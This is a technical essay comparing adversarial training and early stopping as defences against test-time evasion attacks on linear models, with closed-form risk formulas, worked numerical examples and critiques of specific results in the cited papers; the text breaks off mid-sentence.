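# Adversarial training and early stopping as defences against evasion attacks in linear models

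## Linear models, evasion attacks and the two training methods

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input x by a fixed weight and adds up the products to give a score, x·w. In regression the score is the prediction, such as how far a patient's diabetes has advanced. In classification the sign of the score decides between two classes, such as junk mail and wanted mail. An evasion attack changes an input at test time, after training has finished, to make the model err. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual case, in which an adversary manipulates samples to evade a system already in use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the data, the parameters or the code during training.

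Adversarial training minimises the loss on training inputs after changing each one, within a chosen radius, in the way that most increases the loss. Early stopping runs gradient descent on the ordinary loss with unchanged inputs, stops before convergence and keeps the weights reached by then. Both defences limit the size of the weights, which in a linear model determines how far an attacker can move the score.

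Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, point out that linear models can be analysed exactly and still reproduce behaviour seen in much larger models. Linear models are also vulnerable to small perturbations, which counts against the once-popular idea that neural networks are vulnerable because they are nonlinear.

### How far an attacker can move the score

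A change δ to the input shifts the score by δ·w. The attacker may choose any δ whose norm, a measure of a vector's size, is at most the attack radius r. The two common choices of norm are ℓ2, the Euclidean length, and ℓ∞, the largest change to any single feature. The largest shift the attacker can achieve is r‖w‖∗, where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of the weights. *Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) defines the dual norm as the largest value of x·w over inputs x of norm at most one. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute weights.

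For w = (2, −1, 0.5) and r = 0.1, an ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by 0.1. Raising the first and third features and lowering the second increases w·x by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. An ℓ2 attacker can move the input a total distance of 0.1. The best attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight and increases w·x by 0.1 × √5.25 ≈ 0.229. The gap grows quickly with the number of features. A vector of a thousand weights of 0.01 has an ℓ1 norm of 10 but an ℓ2 norm of only about 0.32, so the same radius of 0.1 allows a shift of 1 under ℓ∞ and about 0.03 under ℓ2.

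The worst-case loss follows in two steps. The attack replaces the residual y − x·w by y − x·w − δ·w. As Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, notes for the ℓ2 case, the shifts δ·w fill the whole interval from −r‖w‖ to r‖w‖, and a convex loss is largest at one end of an interval. For squared loss the bad end is the one that pushes the residual further from zero, whichever side it is on:

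max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of (y − (x + δ)·w)² = (|y − x·w| + r‖w‖∗)²

Ribeiro and colleagues prove this for any norm. With the weights above and a residual of 0.5, the ℓ∞ attack raises the squared loss from 0.25 to about 0.72, and the ℓ2 attack raises it to 0.53.

For classification, let the label y be +1 or −1, so that the signed score y(x·w) is positive when the model is right. The attacker lowers this score by r‖w‖∗. In the example, a point with a signed score of 0.3 is still classified correctly under the ℓ2 attack, since 0.3 − 0.229 is positive, but is misclassified under the ℓ∞ attack. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, therefore write the logistic loss under an ℓ∞ attack as ln(1 + exp(−y(x·w) + r‖w‖₁)).

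So adversarial training of a linear model does not require searching for attacks. Neural networks have no such formula in general, so practitioners approximate the worst change, for example by moving every feature by r in the direction that raises the loss (the fast gradient sign method). On a linear model, this method gives the exact worst case for an ℓ∞ attack unless the residual is zero.

### A convex problem with a norm inside the loss

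Adversarial training for regression now amounts to minimising the average of (|y − x·w| + r‖w‖∗)² over the training points. The absolute residual and the norm are both convex in w, so their sum is convex. Because the sum is also never negative, its square is convex too. Every local minimum is therefore a global one, which is not guaranteed for adversarial training of a neural network.

Ridge regression, the classical way of keeping weights small, adds a penalty λ‖w‖₂² to the average squared error. (The Lasso uses the unsquared ℓ1 norm instead.) In adversarial training, the norm is inside the square. Expanding the square gives the average squared error, plus r²‖w‖∗², plus a cross term equal to 2r‖w‖∗ times the average absolute error. The cross term, which ridge lacks, makes the penalty on large weights depend on how badly the model currently fits. This dependence causes most of the differences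 between adversarial training and ordinary penalties.

Scetbon and Dohmatob call the adversarial risk, which is the same worst-case loss averaged over the whole data distribution, non-convex. I think this is a slip, because the squared error is convex in w for each fixed δ, and maxima and averages of convex functions are convex. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) also proves convexity directly for Gaussian features and Euclidean attacks.

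The objective is convex but not smooth, because the norm has a kink at w = 0 and the absolute value has one wherever a residual is zero. Sabelli shows one consequence for stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on one fresh example at a time. In ℓ2 adversarial least squares with noiseless Gaussian data, no constant learning rate guarantees that the weights move steadily towards a minimiser, whereas a suitable constant rate does guarantee this in ordinary least squares without noise.

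### Gradient descent and when to stop it

Gradient descent starts from some weights, here zero, and repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient of the loss. As the steps shrink towards zero, the sequence of weights becomes a continuous path, gradient flow, with a training time t. With unlimited data the path has a simple form. Suppose the labels are y = x·w0 plus independent noise, and the features have mean zero and covariance Σ. The noise then adds only a constant to the expected loss, and the flow follows dw/dt = −Σ(w − w0), up to a constant factor in the speed. Scetbon and Dohmatob give the solution from a start at zero:

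w(t) = (I − exp(−tΣ))w0

When the features are uncorrelated, the matrix exponential reduces to an ordinary exponential for each coordinate. At time t, the weight on a feature with variance s has reached a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of its true value, so gradient descent learns the weights on high-variance features first. For example, at t = 1 the weight on a feature with variance 1 has reached 63% of its true value, while the weight on a feature with variance 0.1 has reached 10%. At t = 5 the figures are 99% and 39%.

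This order is useful against a Euclidean attacker. Suppose both true weights equal 1. Omitting the weak coordinate would add only 0.1 to the standard risk, the expected loss on unchanged test inputs, while omitting the strong one would add 1. Yet both weights contribute equally to the ℓ2 norm, so the attacker can exploit them equally. Stopping at t = 5 adds about 0.037 to the standard risk and reduces the norm of the weights from 1.41 to 1.07, which reduces the attacker's largest shift by about a quarter. The order depends only on the variances, not on what the attacker can easily change.

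Ridge regression shrinks the weights in much the same way. With unlimited data, it gives a coordinate of variance s the fraction s/(s + λ) of its true weight. With λ = 1/t and t = 1, the two coordinates get 50% and 9% of their true weights, compared with 63% and 10% under early stopping. Scetbon and Dohmatob use this similarity to prove that the model stopped at the best time has a risk within a constant factor of the lowest possible under Euclidean attack.

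With limited data, it also matters where the path ends. A model with more features than training points can usually fit every point exactly in infinitely many ways, and each such fit is called an interpolator. For example, w = (2, 1) and w = (2.5, 0) both perfectly fit a single training point with features (2, 1) and label 5. Gradient descent from zero can only reach the first, because the gradient of the squared error for this training point is always a multiple of (2, 1). The first is also the interpolator with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, recall that gradient descent on squared loss finds the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator in general, as does ridge regression when λ goes to zero.

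An algorithm's tendency to pick one solution among the many that fit is its implicit bias. Whether the bias helps depends on the attack. With r = 0.1, an ℓ2 attacker can shift the score of a model with weights (2, 1) by 0.224 and the score of one with weights (2.5, 0) by 0.25. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift them by 0.3 and 0.25 respectively, so the second model is then the less sensitive of the two.

In classification, by contrast, the logistic loss has no minimiser on separable data, so the weights grow without bound and only their direction converges. Feng and Paudice show that adversarial and ordinary training generally converge to different directions, each maximising a different margin.

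### Three definitions of adversarial risk

The adversarial risk of a model is its expected loss when an attacker changes every test input in the worst way the radius allows. This definition does not specify the correct prediction, and authors disagree on what it should be.

Xing and colleagues, and later Scetbon and Dohmatob, compare the prediction at the changed input with the noise-free answer at the original one, using the loss ((x + δ)·w − x·w0)². *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) uses the noisy label y in place of x·w0. *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) argues that an attacker who maximises error against the noisy label must know that label, whereas the noise-free version suits an attacker who acts before the outcome exists. Donhauser and colleagues keep the noise-free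 target but allow only "consistent" perturbations, which satisfy δ·w0 = 0 and so leave the true answer unchanged. Their motivation comes from images, where a change too small to see should not turn one object into another.

An attack on a model with the true weights shows most clearly how much this matters. Let w = w0 = (2, −1, 0.5), with an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.1 and Gaussian label noise of variance 1.

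- Against the noise-free target the risk rises from 0 to r²‖w0‖₂² = 0.0525.
- Against the noisy label it rises from 1 to about 1.418. The cross term in the square no longer vanishes, because the attacker can add his shift to whatever error the noise has already caused.
- Under consistent attacks it stays at 0, since no allowed change moves the score.

The conclusions also differ on whether the true weights, w0, are the most robust. With consistent attacks, they are at every radius. With the noise-free target, Xing and colleagues find that they are the most robust only up to a threshold radius. With noisy labels, Javanmard and colleagues' formula for the best weights shrinks w0 at every positive radius. Shrinking w0 slightly always reduces how far an attacker can move the prediction, by an amount proportional to the shrinkage. Against a noise-free target, the error this adds under attack is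 also proportional to the shrinkage, so at a small radius it can outweigh the gain. With noisy labels, the added error grows only with the square of the shrinkage, so a small enough shrinkage always gives a net gain.

Xing and colleagues remark that the noise-free and noisy risks have similar properties under Gaussian noise. This holds for convexity and for the rates in their lower bounds, but not for the threshold. Some results do transfer from one risk to the other. Peng and Yang show that for absolute loss the noisy-label risk is at most the noise-free risk plus the average size of the noise, so a small noise-free risk guarantees a noisy risk not much above the noise floor. Theorems about which model is optimal do not transfer in this way and have to be checked again under the other definition.

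Classification has the same ambiguity. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort definitions by whether the prediction on the changed input must differ from the model's prediction on the original input, the true label of the original input, or the true label of the changed input. For a simple family of rules over yes/no features, they find that the choice of definition can change the bounds significantly, and they argue for using the true label of the changed input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) raises the practical objection that labels for changed inputs are usually unavailable.

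The objection to a fixed target in regression is that w0 is counted as wrong when its prediction follows a real change in the answer. Holding the target fixed seems right to me if the attacker falsifies the record of an unchanged object, but not if he changes the object itself. The consistent definition avoids this problem, but Donhauser and colleagues observe that training on consistent attacks would require knowing the direction of w0, and with noiseless data would recover w0 itself. They therefore study ridge estimators trained without perturbations.

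### What a fair comparison needs

Both defences must be tested against the same attack, with the same norm and radius. The radius alone does not determine how large an attack is. With 10,000 features, an ℓ∞ change of size 0.1 can have a Euclidean length of 10. An attack can also do more damage when its norm differs from the one minimised in fitting the model. Ribeiro and colleagues bound how much an attack can worsen the error of the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator, and for ℓ∞ attacks their bound grows with the square root of the number of features.

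The radius used in training can differ from the radius at test time, and Javanmard and colleagues vary the former while holding the latter fixed. Like the stopping time in gradient descent, the training radius must be chosen, and the result depends heavily on what the person choosing it knows. Scetbon and Dohmatob take the stopping time with the lowest true adversarial risk, which nobody can compute without knowing w0 and Σ. Donhauser and colleagues choose their ridge penalty by the same kind of oracle and say that in practice one would use cross-validation. An oracle result shows that a good model lies somewhere on the path, but not that a practitioner would find it. Comparing an oracle-stopped model with adversarial training at one fixed radius biases the comparison in favour of early stopping.

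The realistic alternative is to tune both methods on held-out data. This takes little computation for linear models, because the worst-case loss at each held-out point has an exact closed form. But since held-out labels are noisy, this tuning targets the noisy-label risk and may give a different stopping time or training radius from the one derived in a theorem about the noise-free risk.

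## Exact risks with unlimited data when the attack is Euclidean

With unlimited data, gradient descent on the ordinary squared loss converges to the true weights w0, whatever the label noise. There is no overfitting, so the only reason to stop early is the attack itself. A good stopping time exists exactly when the path from zero to w0 passes close to the most robust linear model. For Gaussian features and Euclidean attacks it always does, but for attacks in other norms it can miss by an arbitrarily large factor.

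### The risk formula

Suppose the features are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and measure the error against the noise-free answer x·w0. The worst-case loss at x is then (|x·(w − w0)| + r‖w‖)², where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean norm. The error x·(w − w0) is a weighted sum of Gaussian features, so it is Gaussian too. Its standard deviation is the square root of (w − w0)·Σ(w − w0), written ‖w − w0‖_Σ. A Gaussian variable with standard deviation a has mean square a² and mean absolute value c0·a, where c0 = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798. Expanding the square and averaging gives the formula that Scetbon and Dohmatob use throughout:

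adversarial risk = ‖w − w0‖²_Σ + 2c0 r ‖w − w0‖_Σ ‖w‖ + r²‖w‖²

The first term is the standard risk, and the last is the square of the largest shift the attacker can cause in the prediction. The middle term arises because the attacker knows whether the prediction is too high or too low and pushes it further in that direction. If a shift of the same size had a random sign, the risk would be the sum of the first and last terms only. When the model's typical error equals the attacker's shift, the middle term adds 80% to that sum.

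The formula depends on the Gaussian assumption only through c0. For other distributions, the ratio of the mean absolute error to the standard deviation can vary with w, and the formula then fails. Xing and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that image data, for example, may not be Gaussian.

Scetbon and Dohmatob call the whole risk non-convex, perhaps because its middle term is a product of two norms, which need not be convex. For example, when Σ = I, ‖w0‖ = 1 and w = γw0 with γ between 0 and 1, the middle term is 2c0 rγ(1 − γ), which is concave in γ. But the whole risk has second derivative 2(1 − 2c0 r + r²), which is positive at every radius because c0 is below 1. Convexity makes optimality easy to check, because a model is the global optimum if no small change lowers its risk.

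### When the true weights are best, and when zero is

Start at w0, where the model makes no error without an attack and the adversarial risk is r²‖w0‖². Now add a small vector h to the weights. The last term of the formula changes by about 2r² w0·h, which is a gain if h points against w0. The middle term rises from zero to about 2c0 r‖w0‖‖h‖_Σ. Both changes are proportional to the size of h, so for a small enough r the loss outweighs the gain in every direction. The most favourable direction for the attacker's target is h = −Σ⁻¹w0, up to scale. Comparing the gain and the loss there shows that w0 is optimal exactly when

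r ≤ c0‖w0‖ / ‖w0‖_Σ⁻¹

where ‖w0‖_Σ⁻¹ is the square root of w0·Σ⁻¹w0.

The same reasoning works at the zero model, which ignores its input and has risk ‖w0‖²_Σ under any attack. Adding h lowers the standard risk by about 2h·Σw0 and raises the middle term by 2c0 r‖w0‖_Σ‖h‖. The best direction is h = Σw0, and even this does not pay when

r ≥ ‖Σw0‖ / (c0‖w0‖_Σ)

Both thresholds depend on the direction of w0 but not on its length. For uncorrelated features of variance 1, they are c0 ≈ 0.798 and 1/c0 ≈ 1.253, whatever the number of features. In high dimensions, these are small compared with the length of the input. With 10,000 such features, a typical input has length 100, so a change of about 0.8% of that length is enough to make w0 suboptimal, and at about 1.25% it is best to ignore the input. Such small changes are enough because the attacker moves the input entirely along w0, and the input's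 standard deviation in that direction is only 1.

Low-variance features reduce the lower threshold. For uncorrelated features, this threshold is c0 times the square root of the harmonic mean of the variances, weighted by the squared true weights, and a single small variance can dominate that mean. With variances 4 and 0.25 and w0 = (1, 1), the thresholds are about 0.547 and 2.437.

Scetbon and Dohmatob restate these thresholds in their Proposition 4.2, but the main text misprints the lower limit of the second case, with ‖Σw0‖ in place of ‖w0‖. In the example above, the printed limit would be 1.551, so an attack of radius 1 would fall under neither case. Their appendix has the correct limit and the proof uses it, so the error doesn't affect the result.

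Beyond the lower threshold, w0 can become a very poor choice. Its risk grows as r²‖w0‖², while the zero model's risk is at most ‖w0‖²_Σ, so the ratio of w0's risk to the lowest possible risk is at least r²‖w0‖²/‖w0‖²_Σ. This bound is informative only when r exceeds ‖w0‖_Σ/‖w0‖, and it grows without limit as r increases. Gradient descent run to convergence can therefore be arbitrarily bad even against a Euclidean attacker.

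### The optimum between the thresholds

Between the two thresholds the risk has a smooth minimum, where its gradient is zero. Write a for ‖w − w0‖_Σ and b for ‖w‖. Setting the gradient to zero gives

(1 + c0 r b/a) Σ(w − w0) + (r² + c0 r a/b) w = 0

Dividing by the first bracket turns this into the equation for ridge regression with unlimited data, whose solution is w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σw0. The most robust model is therefore a ridge model, as Xing and colleagues prove, with the penalty

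λ = (r² + c0 r a/b) / (1 + c0 r b/a)

Since a and b depend on λ, this equation usually has to be solved numerically. Xing and colleagues show that the solution is unique. λ would be r² without the middle term of the risk. That term lowers λ when the model's error a is smaller than the attacker's shift rb, and raises it when a is larger.

When Σ = I, every ridge model is a multiple of w0, and the best multiple is (1 − c0 r)/(1 − 2c0 r + r²). At r = 1 the best multiple is exactly one half, and its risk is (1 + c0)/2 ≈ 0.899 times ‖w0‖², compared with ‖w0‖² for both w0 and the zero model. The table gives more values, with ‖w0‖ = 1. The stopping time is when gradient flow, whose weights are (1 − e^(−t))w0, reaches the best multiple.

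| Attack radius r | Best multiple of w0 | Stopping time t | Lowest adversarial risk | Adversarial risk of w0 | Standard risk of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | never stop | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.754 | 1.40 | 0.787 | 0.810 | 0.060 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.899 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| 1.1 | 0.269 | 0.31 | 0.967 | 1.210 | 0.534 |
| 1.2 | 0.081 | 0.08 | 0.997 | 1.440 | 0.845 |
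| 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.690 | 1.000 |

The optimal stopping time is very sensitive to the radius. As r increases from 0.8 to 1.25, it falls from infinity to zero, and the standard risk rises from zero to its maximum. But stopping at exactly the right time brings only a modest gain here. Choosing the better of w0 and the zero model gives a risk at most about 11% above the optimum, and the gap is that large only at r = 1.

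The gain is larger when the variances differ. In one of Xing and colleagues' simulated designs, 300 correlated features have unequal variances, and the true weight vector has length 1 and is nonzero for only ten of them. At r = 2 the risk is 4.0 for w0, 1.894 for the zero model and 1.309 for the ridge optimum, which is 31% lower than for the zero model.

When features are correlated, the robust optimum can also put weight on a feature that has no influence on the answer. Suppose two features of variance 1 have correlation 0.5, and only the first matters, so w0 = (1, 0). A ridge penalty of 0.5 gives weights of 0.625 and 0.125. Spreading the weight over both features lowers the Euclidean norm while keeping much of the accuracy. Xing and colleagues point out that the robust optimum therefore need not be sparse, even when w0 is.

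Because the penalty depends only on r, Σ and w0, Xing and colleagues suggest a direct method that needs neither adversarial training nor early stopping. It estimates w0 and Σ by ordinary means, solves for λ and computes the ridge model. With unlimited data, this gives the exact optimum.

### How close the best stopping time comes

When all features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, gradient flow passes through every point c·w0 with c between 0 and 1, so the best stopping time gives the optimum exactly. Outside the two thresholds, the best stopping time gives the optimum exactly for any Σ, because the optimum is either zero, where the flow starts, or w0, where it ends.

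In the remaining cases early stopping always falls slightly short. Along a direction of variance s, ridge regression leaves a fraction λ/(s + λ) of the true weight unlearned, and gradient flow stopped at time t leaves e^(−ts). The two agree only if t = ln(1 + s/λ)/s, which differs for every s. If w0 has components in directions of different variance, no single stopping time matches the ridge optimum, and since that optimum is unique, the stopped model has a strictly higher risk. Scetbon and Dohmatob report exact equality between the two risks in a plotted example with two features, presumably because the gap was too small to see.

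Their Proposition 4.2 shows that the adversarial risk at the best stopping time is at most 1.6862 times the lowest possible. The constant comes from *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018), which compared gradient flow with ridge regression without an attack. The proof matches the ridge penalty λ with the stopping time t = 1/λ and compares the two models in each direction, with x = ts for a direction of variance s.

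1. Gradient flow leaves e^(−x) of the true weight unlearned and ridge leaves 1/(1 + x). Since e^x is at least 1 + x, the flow leaves no more than ridge does. Its error ‖w − w0‖_Σ is therefore no larger.
2. Gradient flow has learned 1 − e^(−x) of the true weight and ridge has learned x/(1 + x). The ratio of the two peaks at about 1.2984, near x = 1.79, so the norm of the stopped weights is at most 1.2985 times that of the ridge weights.
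3. In the risk formula, a norm 1.2985 times as large has the same effect as an attack radius 1.2985 times as large. This multiplies the last term by 1.2985² and the middle term by 1.2985, so the whole risk grows by at most 1.2985².
4. The most robust model is the ridge model with the penalty found above. Stopping at the matching time therefore costs at most this factor, and the best stopping time can only do better.

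The square of 1.2985 is in fact 1.6861, which both papers give as 1.6862.

In Ali and colleagues' setting, the same two comparisons arise for a different reason. They study how far the fitted weights lie from w0 when the data are limited and noisy. Part of this error comes from weight not yet learned, and the rest from noise fitted along with the signal. Their bound holds for the error in the weights at every w0, but for predictions on new inputs they prove it only on average over w0, because the path depends on the sample covariance while the test inputs have covariance Σ. With unlimited data the two covariances are equal, so Scetbon and Dohmatob can prove a bound for each fixed w0.

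The constant is pessimistic because the proof ignores how much smaller the flow's error is than ridge's. At x = 1.79, where the flow's weight exceeds ridge's by 30%, the flow has less than half as much left to learn as ridge does. Another inequality from Ali and colleagues accounts for both effects together and lowers the factor to 1.2147. They proved it for optimally tuned models without an attack. Extending it to the adversarial risk takes a short extra argument, which is not taken from either paper.

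For any positive number μ, the product 2rab is at most μa² + r²b²/μ. The adversarial risk is therefore at most

(1 + c0 μ)a² + (1 + c0/μ)r²b²

which is an ordinary ridge objective. Choose μ to be the value of rb/a at the most robust model. The bound then equals the true risk at that model, and the same model also minimises the bound. It remains to compare gradient flow with ridge on a ridge objective. In a direction with x = ts, the ratio of their contributions is (1 + x)(e^(−2x) + (1 − e^(−x))²/x), and Ali and colleagues show that this never exceeds 1.2147. So early stopping at the right time costs at most about 21% against a Euclidean attacker.

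The results above assume infinitely small steps. With large steps, gradient descent matches ridge less closely. If the step size is one over the largest variance, a single step learns the corresponding weight completely, whereas ridge at the matching penalty learns half of it. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves a cruder comparison that allows steps of this size and applies to any smooth convex loss. Using its inequality in the argument above gives a factor of 4 instead of 1.2147. For losses other than squared error, the inequality still links gradient descent to ridge penalties, but it does not by itself bound the risk under attack.

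### An example with unequal variances

Take uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 0.25, true weights w0 = (1, 1) and an attack of radius 1, which lies between the thresholds of 0.547 and 2.437. The risks are:

| Model | Weights | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero model | (0, 0) | 4.25 |
| True weights | (1, 1) | 2.00 |
| Gradient flow stopped at t ≈ 0.55 | (0.89, 0.13) | 1.747 |
| Ridge optimum, λ ≈ 0.41 | (0.91, 0.38) | 1.665 |

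The best-stopped model is about 5% worse than the optimum, well within both bounds. It is worse because gradient flow learns the strong feature too fast relative to the weak one. The optimum has 91% of the strong feature's weight and 38% of the weak one's. Gradient flow doesn't reach 38% on the weak feature until t ≈ 1.9, when it has already learned more than 99.9% of the strong feature's weight.

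The risk along the path also has two low points. It falls to 1.747 at t ≈ 0.55, rises to about 1.796 near t = 1.1, falls again to 1.758 near t = 2.6 and then climbs towards 2.0. The risk is convex in the weights, but the path bends, running first along the strong feature and then along the weak one, so it can approach the optimum twice. If the radius drops below about 0.98, the later low point becomes the lower one, and the ideal stopping time jumps from roughly 0.55 to 2.7. A rule that stops as soon as the risk begins to rise would miss this later point, although at a radius near 0.98 the two low points are almost equal, so the risk would be only slightly higher.

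### The value of learning strong features first

Early stopping compares much more favourably with w0 when there are many weak features. Scetbon and Dohmatob construct a case in which the variance of the k-th feature is k^(−β) for some β above 1, the true weights are random and of similar size, and the attack radius is 1/√d. As the number of features d grows, the lowest possible adversarial risk tends to zero, while the risk of every multiple of w0 stays above a fixed positive level. The risk of gradient flow stays within a constant factor of the optimum, so it also tends to zero.

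A calculation with 10,000 features shows the size of the effect. Let the k-th variance be 1/k², let every true weight be 1 and let r = 0.01, which is less than 1% of the typical length of an input. The true weights have an adversarial risk of 1.0, and no multiple of them has a lower risk. The ridge optimum has a risk of about 0.028, and gradient flow stopped near t = 6,000 has a risk of about 0.029.

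By then the flow has learned most of the weight on the first 80 or so features and little of the rest. The remaining features contribute less than 1% of the variance of the answer but more than 99% of ‖w0‖², so leaving them out removes nearly all of the attacker's influence on the prediction and barely reduces accuracy. Shrinking all weights equally cannot do this, so early stopping helps against a Euclidean attacker mainly because of the order in which gradient descent learns the weights, and much less because it keeps them small overall.

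### The effect of label noise

So far the error has been measured against the noise-free answer. If it is measured against a noisy label y = x·w0 + ε, where ε is independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², the model's error on an unchanged input has variance ‖w − w0‖²_Σ + σ². The derivation is otherwise the same, so the risk formula keeps its form, with ‖w − w0‖_Σ replaced by

√(‖w − w0‖²_Σ + σ²)

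Javanmard and colleagues give this risk for uncorrelated features of variance 1. The results for general Σ in the rest of this discussion of noise are calculated from the formula, not taken from a paper.

When σ is positive, the square root is smooth at w0, so the lower threshold disappears for every Σ. The true weights are never optimal for r above 0, and some finite stopping time always beats running gradient descent to convergence.

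The upper threshold falls too, to ‖Σw0‖ divided by c0√(‖w0‖²_Σ + σ²). With Σ = I, ‖w0‖ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the zero model becomes optimal at r = 1.121 instead of 1.253. For r between zero and this threshold, the optimum is still a ridge model, and the earlier equation gives its penalty after the same replacement.

For σ = r = 0.5, Σ = I and ‖w0‖ = 1, the model with the lowest risk against noisy labels is about 0.73w0, which gradient flow reaches at t ≈ 1.31. Its risk is 0.787, and the risk of w0 is 14% higher, at 0.899. Against the noise-free answer, w0 is optimal with a risk of 0.25, and the risk of 0.73w0 is 45% higher, at 0.363. Whether one should stop early therefore depends on which definition of risk is used.

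### Adversarial training with unlimited data

With unlimited data, label noise influences the model learned by adversarial training but not the one learned by gradient descent on the ordinary loss. Scetbon and Dohmatob's remark that it has no influence on the learned model is true only of gradient descent. As the training set grows, the objective of adversarial training approaches the noisy-label risk at the training radius. If this radius equals the attack radius, adversarial training therefore finds the model with the lowest noisy-label risk, without requiring knowledge of w0, Σ or σ.

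Early stopping approaches this optimum without reaching it, and only at an oracle stopping time. The factor of 1.2147 still holds with label noise, which adds the same constant to the squared error of every model. Tuning on unlimited held-out data would find the best stopping time, but choosing it with few samples is a separate problem.

When Σ = I, the two methods can reach the same models. Javanmard and colleagues trace the best possible trade-off between standard and adversarial risk by minimising weighted sums of the two, and find that every model on this trade-off curve is a multiple of w0. Gradient flow passes through all of these multiples, and adversarial training reaches them as the training radius varies.

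When the variances are unequal, adversarial training keeps an advantage over early stopping even if the goal is a low noise-free risk, although training at the full attack radius then shrinks the weights too much. With noisy labels, its solutions are all ridge models, and their penalty rises continuously from zero to infinity as the training radius grows from zero. Some training radius therefore gives the exact noise-free optimum. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, label noise of standard deviation 0.5 and an attack of radius 1, that training radius is about 0.65 and gives the optimal risk of 1.665. The risk of gradient flow is at least 1.747 at every stopping time.

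## Exact risks with unlimited data when the attack uses another norm

Gradient descent on the ordinary loss follows the same path from zero to w0 whatever the attack, but the most robust model depends on the attack norm. The Gaussian risk formula holds for every norm if the dual norm ‖w‖∗ replaces the Euclidean norm of the weights, so the loss from early stopping can still be computed exactly, and for some attacks it has no upper limit.

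### An attack that is cheap on one feature

In a Mahalanobis attack, the perturbation δ must satisfy √(δ·Bδ) ≤ r for a given symmetric matrix B with positive eigenvalues. If B is diagonal, an attacker who changes only one feature can move it by up to r/√b, where b is that feature's diagonal entry. The dual norm is √(w·B⁻¹w), so a weight counts for more when the attacker can move its feature further.

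Scetbon and Dohmatob take two uncorrelated features of variance 1, with B = diag(1/m, m) and w0 = (1/√m, 1). With m = 100 and r = 1, the attacker can move the first feature by 10, or ten standard deviations, but the second by only 0.1. The first feature accounts for only about 1% of the variance of the answer, yet attacking it alone shifts the prediction of w0 by 10 × 0.1 = 1, compared with 0.1 for attacking the second alone.

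| Model | Weights | Standard risk | Attacker's largest shift | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero model | (0, 0) | 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 |
| True weights | (0.1, 1) | 0 | 1.005 | 1.01 |
| Best stopped gradient flow | (0.05, 0.5) | 0.253 | 0.502 | 0.908 |
| Second feature only | (0, 1) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.036 |
| Optimum | (0.001, 0.990) | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 0.0356 |

Because both variances are 1, gradient flow learns both weights at the same relative speed and only rescales w0. The second weight is ten times the first at every stopping time, so the model cannot use the second feature without also putting weight on the first, which the attack can exploit. A robust model needs almost no weight on the first feature, so the best early-stopped model has over 25 times the risk of the simple model (0, 1).

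At r = 1 the ratio between the best stopped risk and the optimum is exactly (m + 1)²/(4m), or roughly m/4. At any other fixed radius, the ratio also grows without limit as m increases. The risk of γw0 is (1 + 1/m)[(1 − γ)² + 2c0 rγ(1 − γ) + r²γ²], and the minimum of the bracketed factor over γ is positive and does not depend on m. The risk of (0, 1) is (1 + 2c0 r + r²)/m, which tends to zero. This proves Scetbon and Dohmatob's Proposition 4.4 more directly than their own proof, which solves for the optimum.

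The attack in this example is large. It moves a feature by ten standard deviations, which amounts to overwriting it, and the problem gets worse as m grows. With ℓ∞ attacks, however, early stopping can fail even when every feature changes by only a fraction of its standard deviation.

### Many small weights under an ℓ∞ attack

The dual norm for an ℓ∞ attack is ℓ1, and many tiny weights can have a large ℓ1 norm while contributing almost nothing to the prediction. As an example not taken from a paper, let Σ = I, and let w0 have one weight of 1 and 10,000 weights of 0.001. The small weights account for 1% of the variance of the answer but 10 of the 11 units of the ℓ1 norm.

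At r = 0.1 the attacker can shift the prediction of w0 by 1.1, which gives a risk of 1.21. The zero model has a risk of 1.01. The best multiple of w0, which is also the best stopped gradient flow, is about 0.28w0 and has a risk of about 0.974. Keeping the large weight and dropping all the others gives a risk of about 0.036, which is 27 times lower than that of the best multiple. Against a Euclidean attack of the same radius, w0 itself would be optimal, with a risk of 0.0101.

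Scetbon and Dohmatob prove in Proposition 5.3 that the gap can grow without limit even as the attack radius tends to zero. In their construction, √d of the weights are slightly above 1, and all the others equal the attack radius, which is 1/(d^(1/4) log d). The gap grows only like (log d)². With a million features, the sparse model in their proof has a risk of about 18.8, and the best multiple of w0 has a risk of about 56.7, which is only three times as large.

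The two separate much faster in a more general version of the example above. This version has one weight of 1, N weights of N^(−3/4) and a radius of N^(−1/4), which gives the numbers above when N = 10,000. The zero model and w0 both have risks above 1. By the risk formula, no multiple of w0 has a risk below (1 + c0)/2 ≈ 0.899. The model that keeps only the large weight has a risk of 2(1 + c0)/√N. The ratio between these last two risks is therefore at least √N/4, which is 250 for a million small weights.

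### When rescaling the true weights is enough

Uniform shrinkage, meaning a model of the form γw0, does work against ℓ∞ attacks when the true weights are of similar size and the features are well conditioned. Scetbon and Dohmatob assume that ‖w0‖₁ is at least c√d‖w0‖₂ for some positive c. The best multiple of w0 is then within a factor

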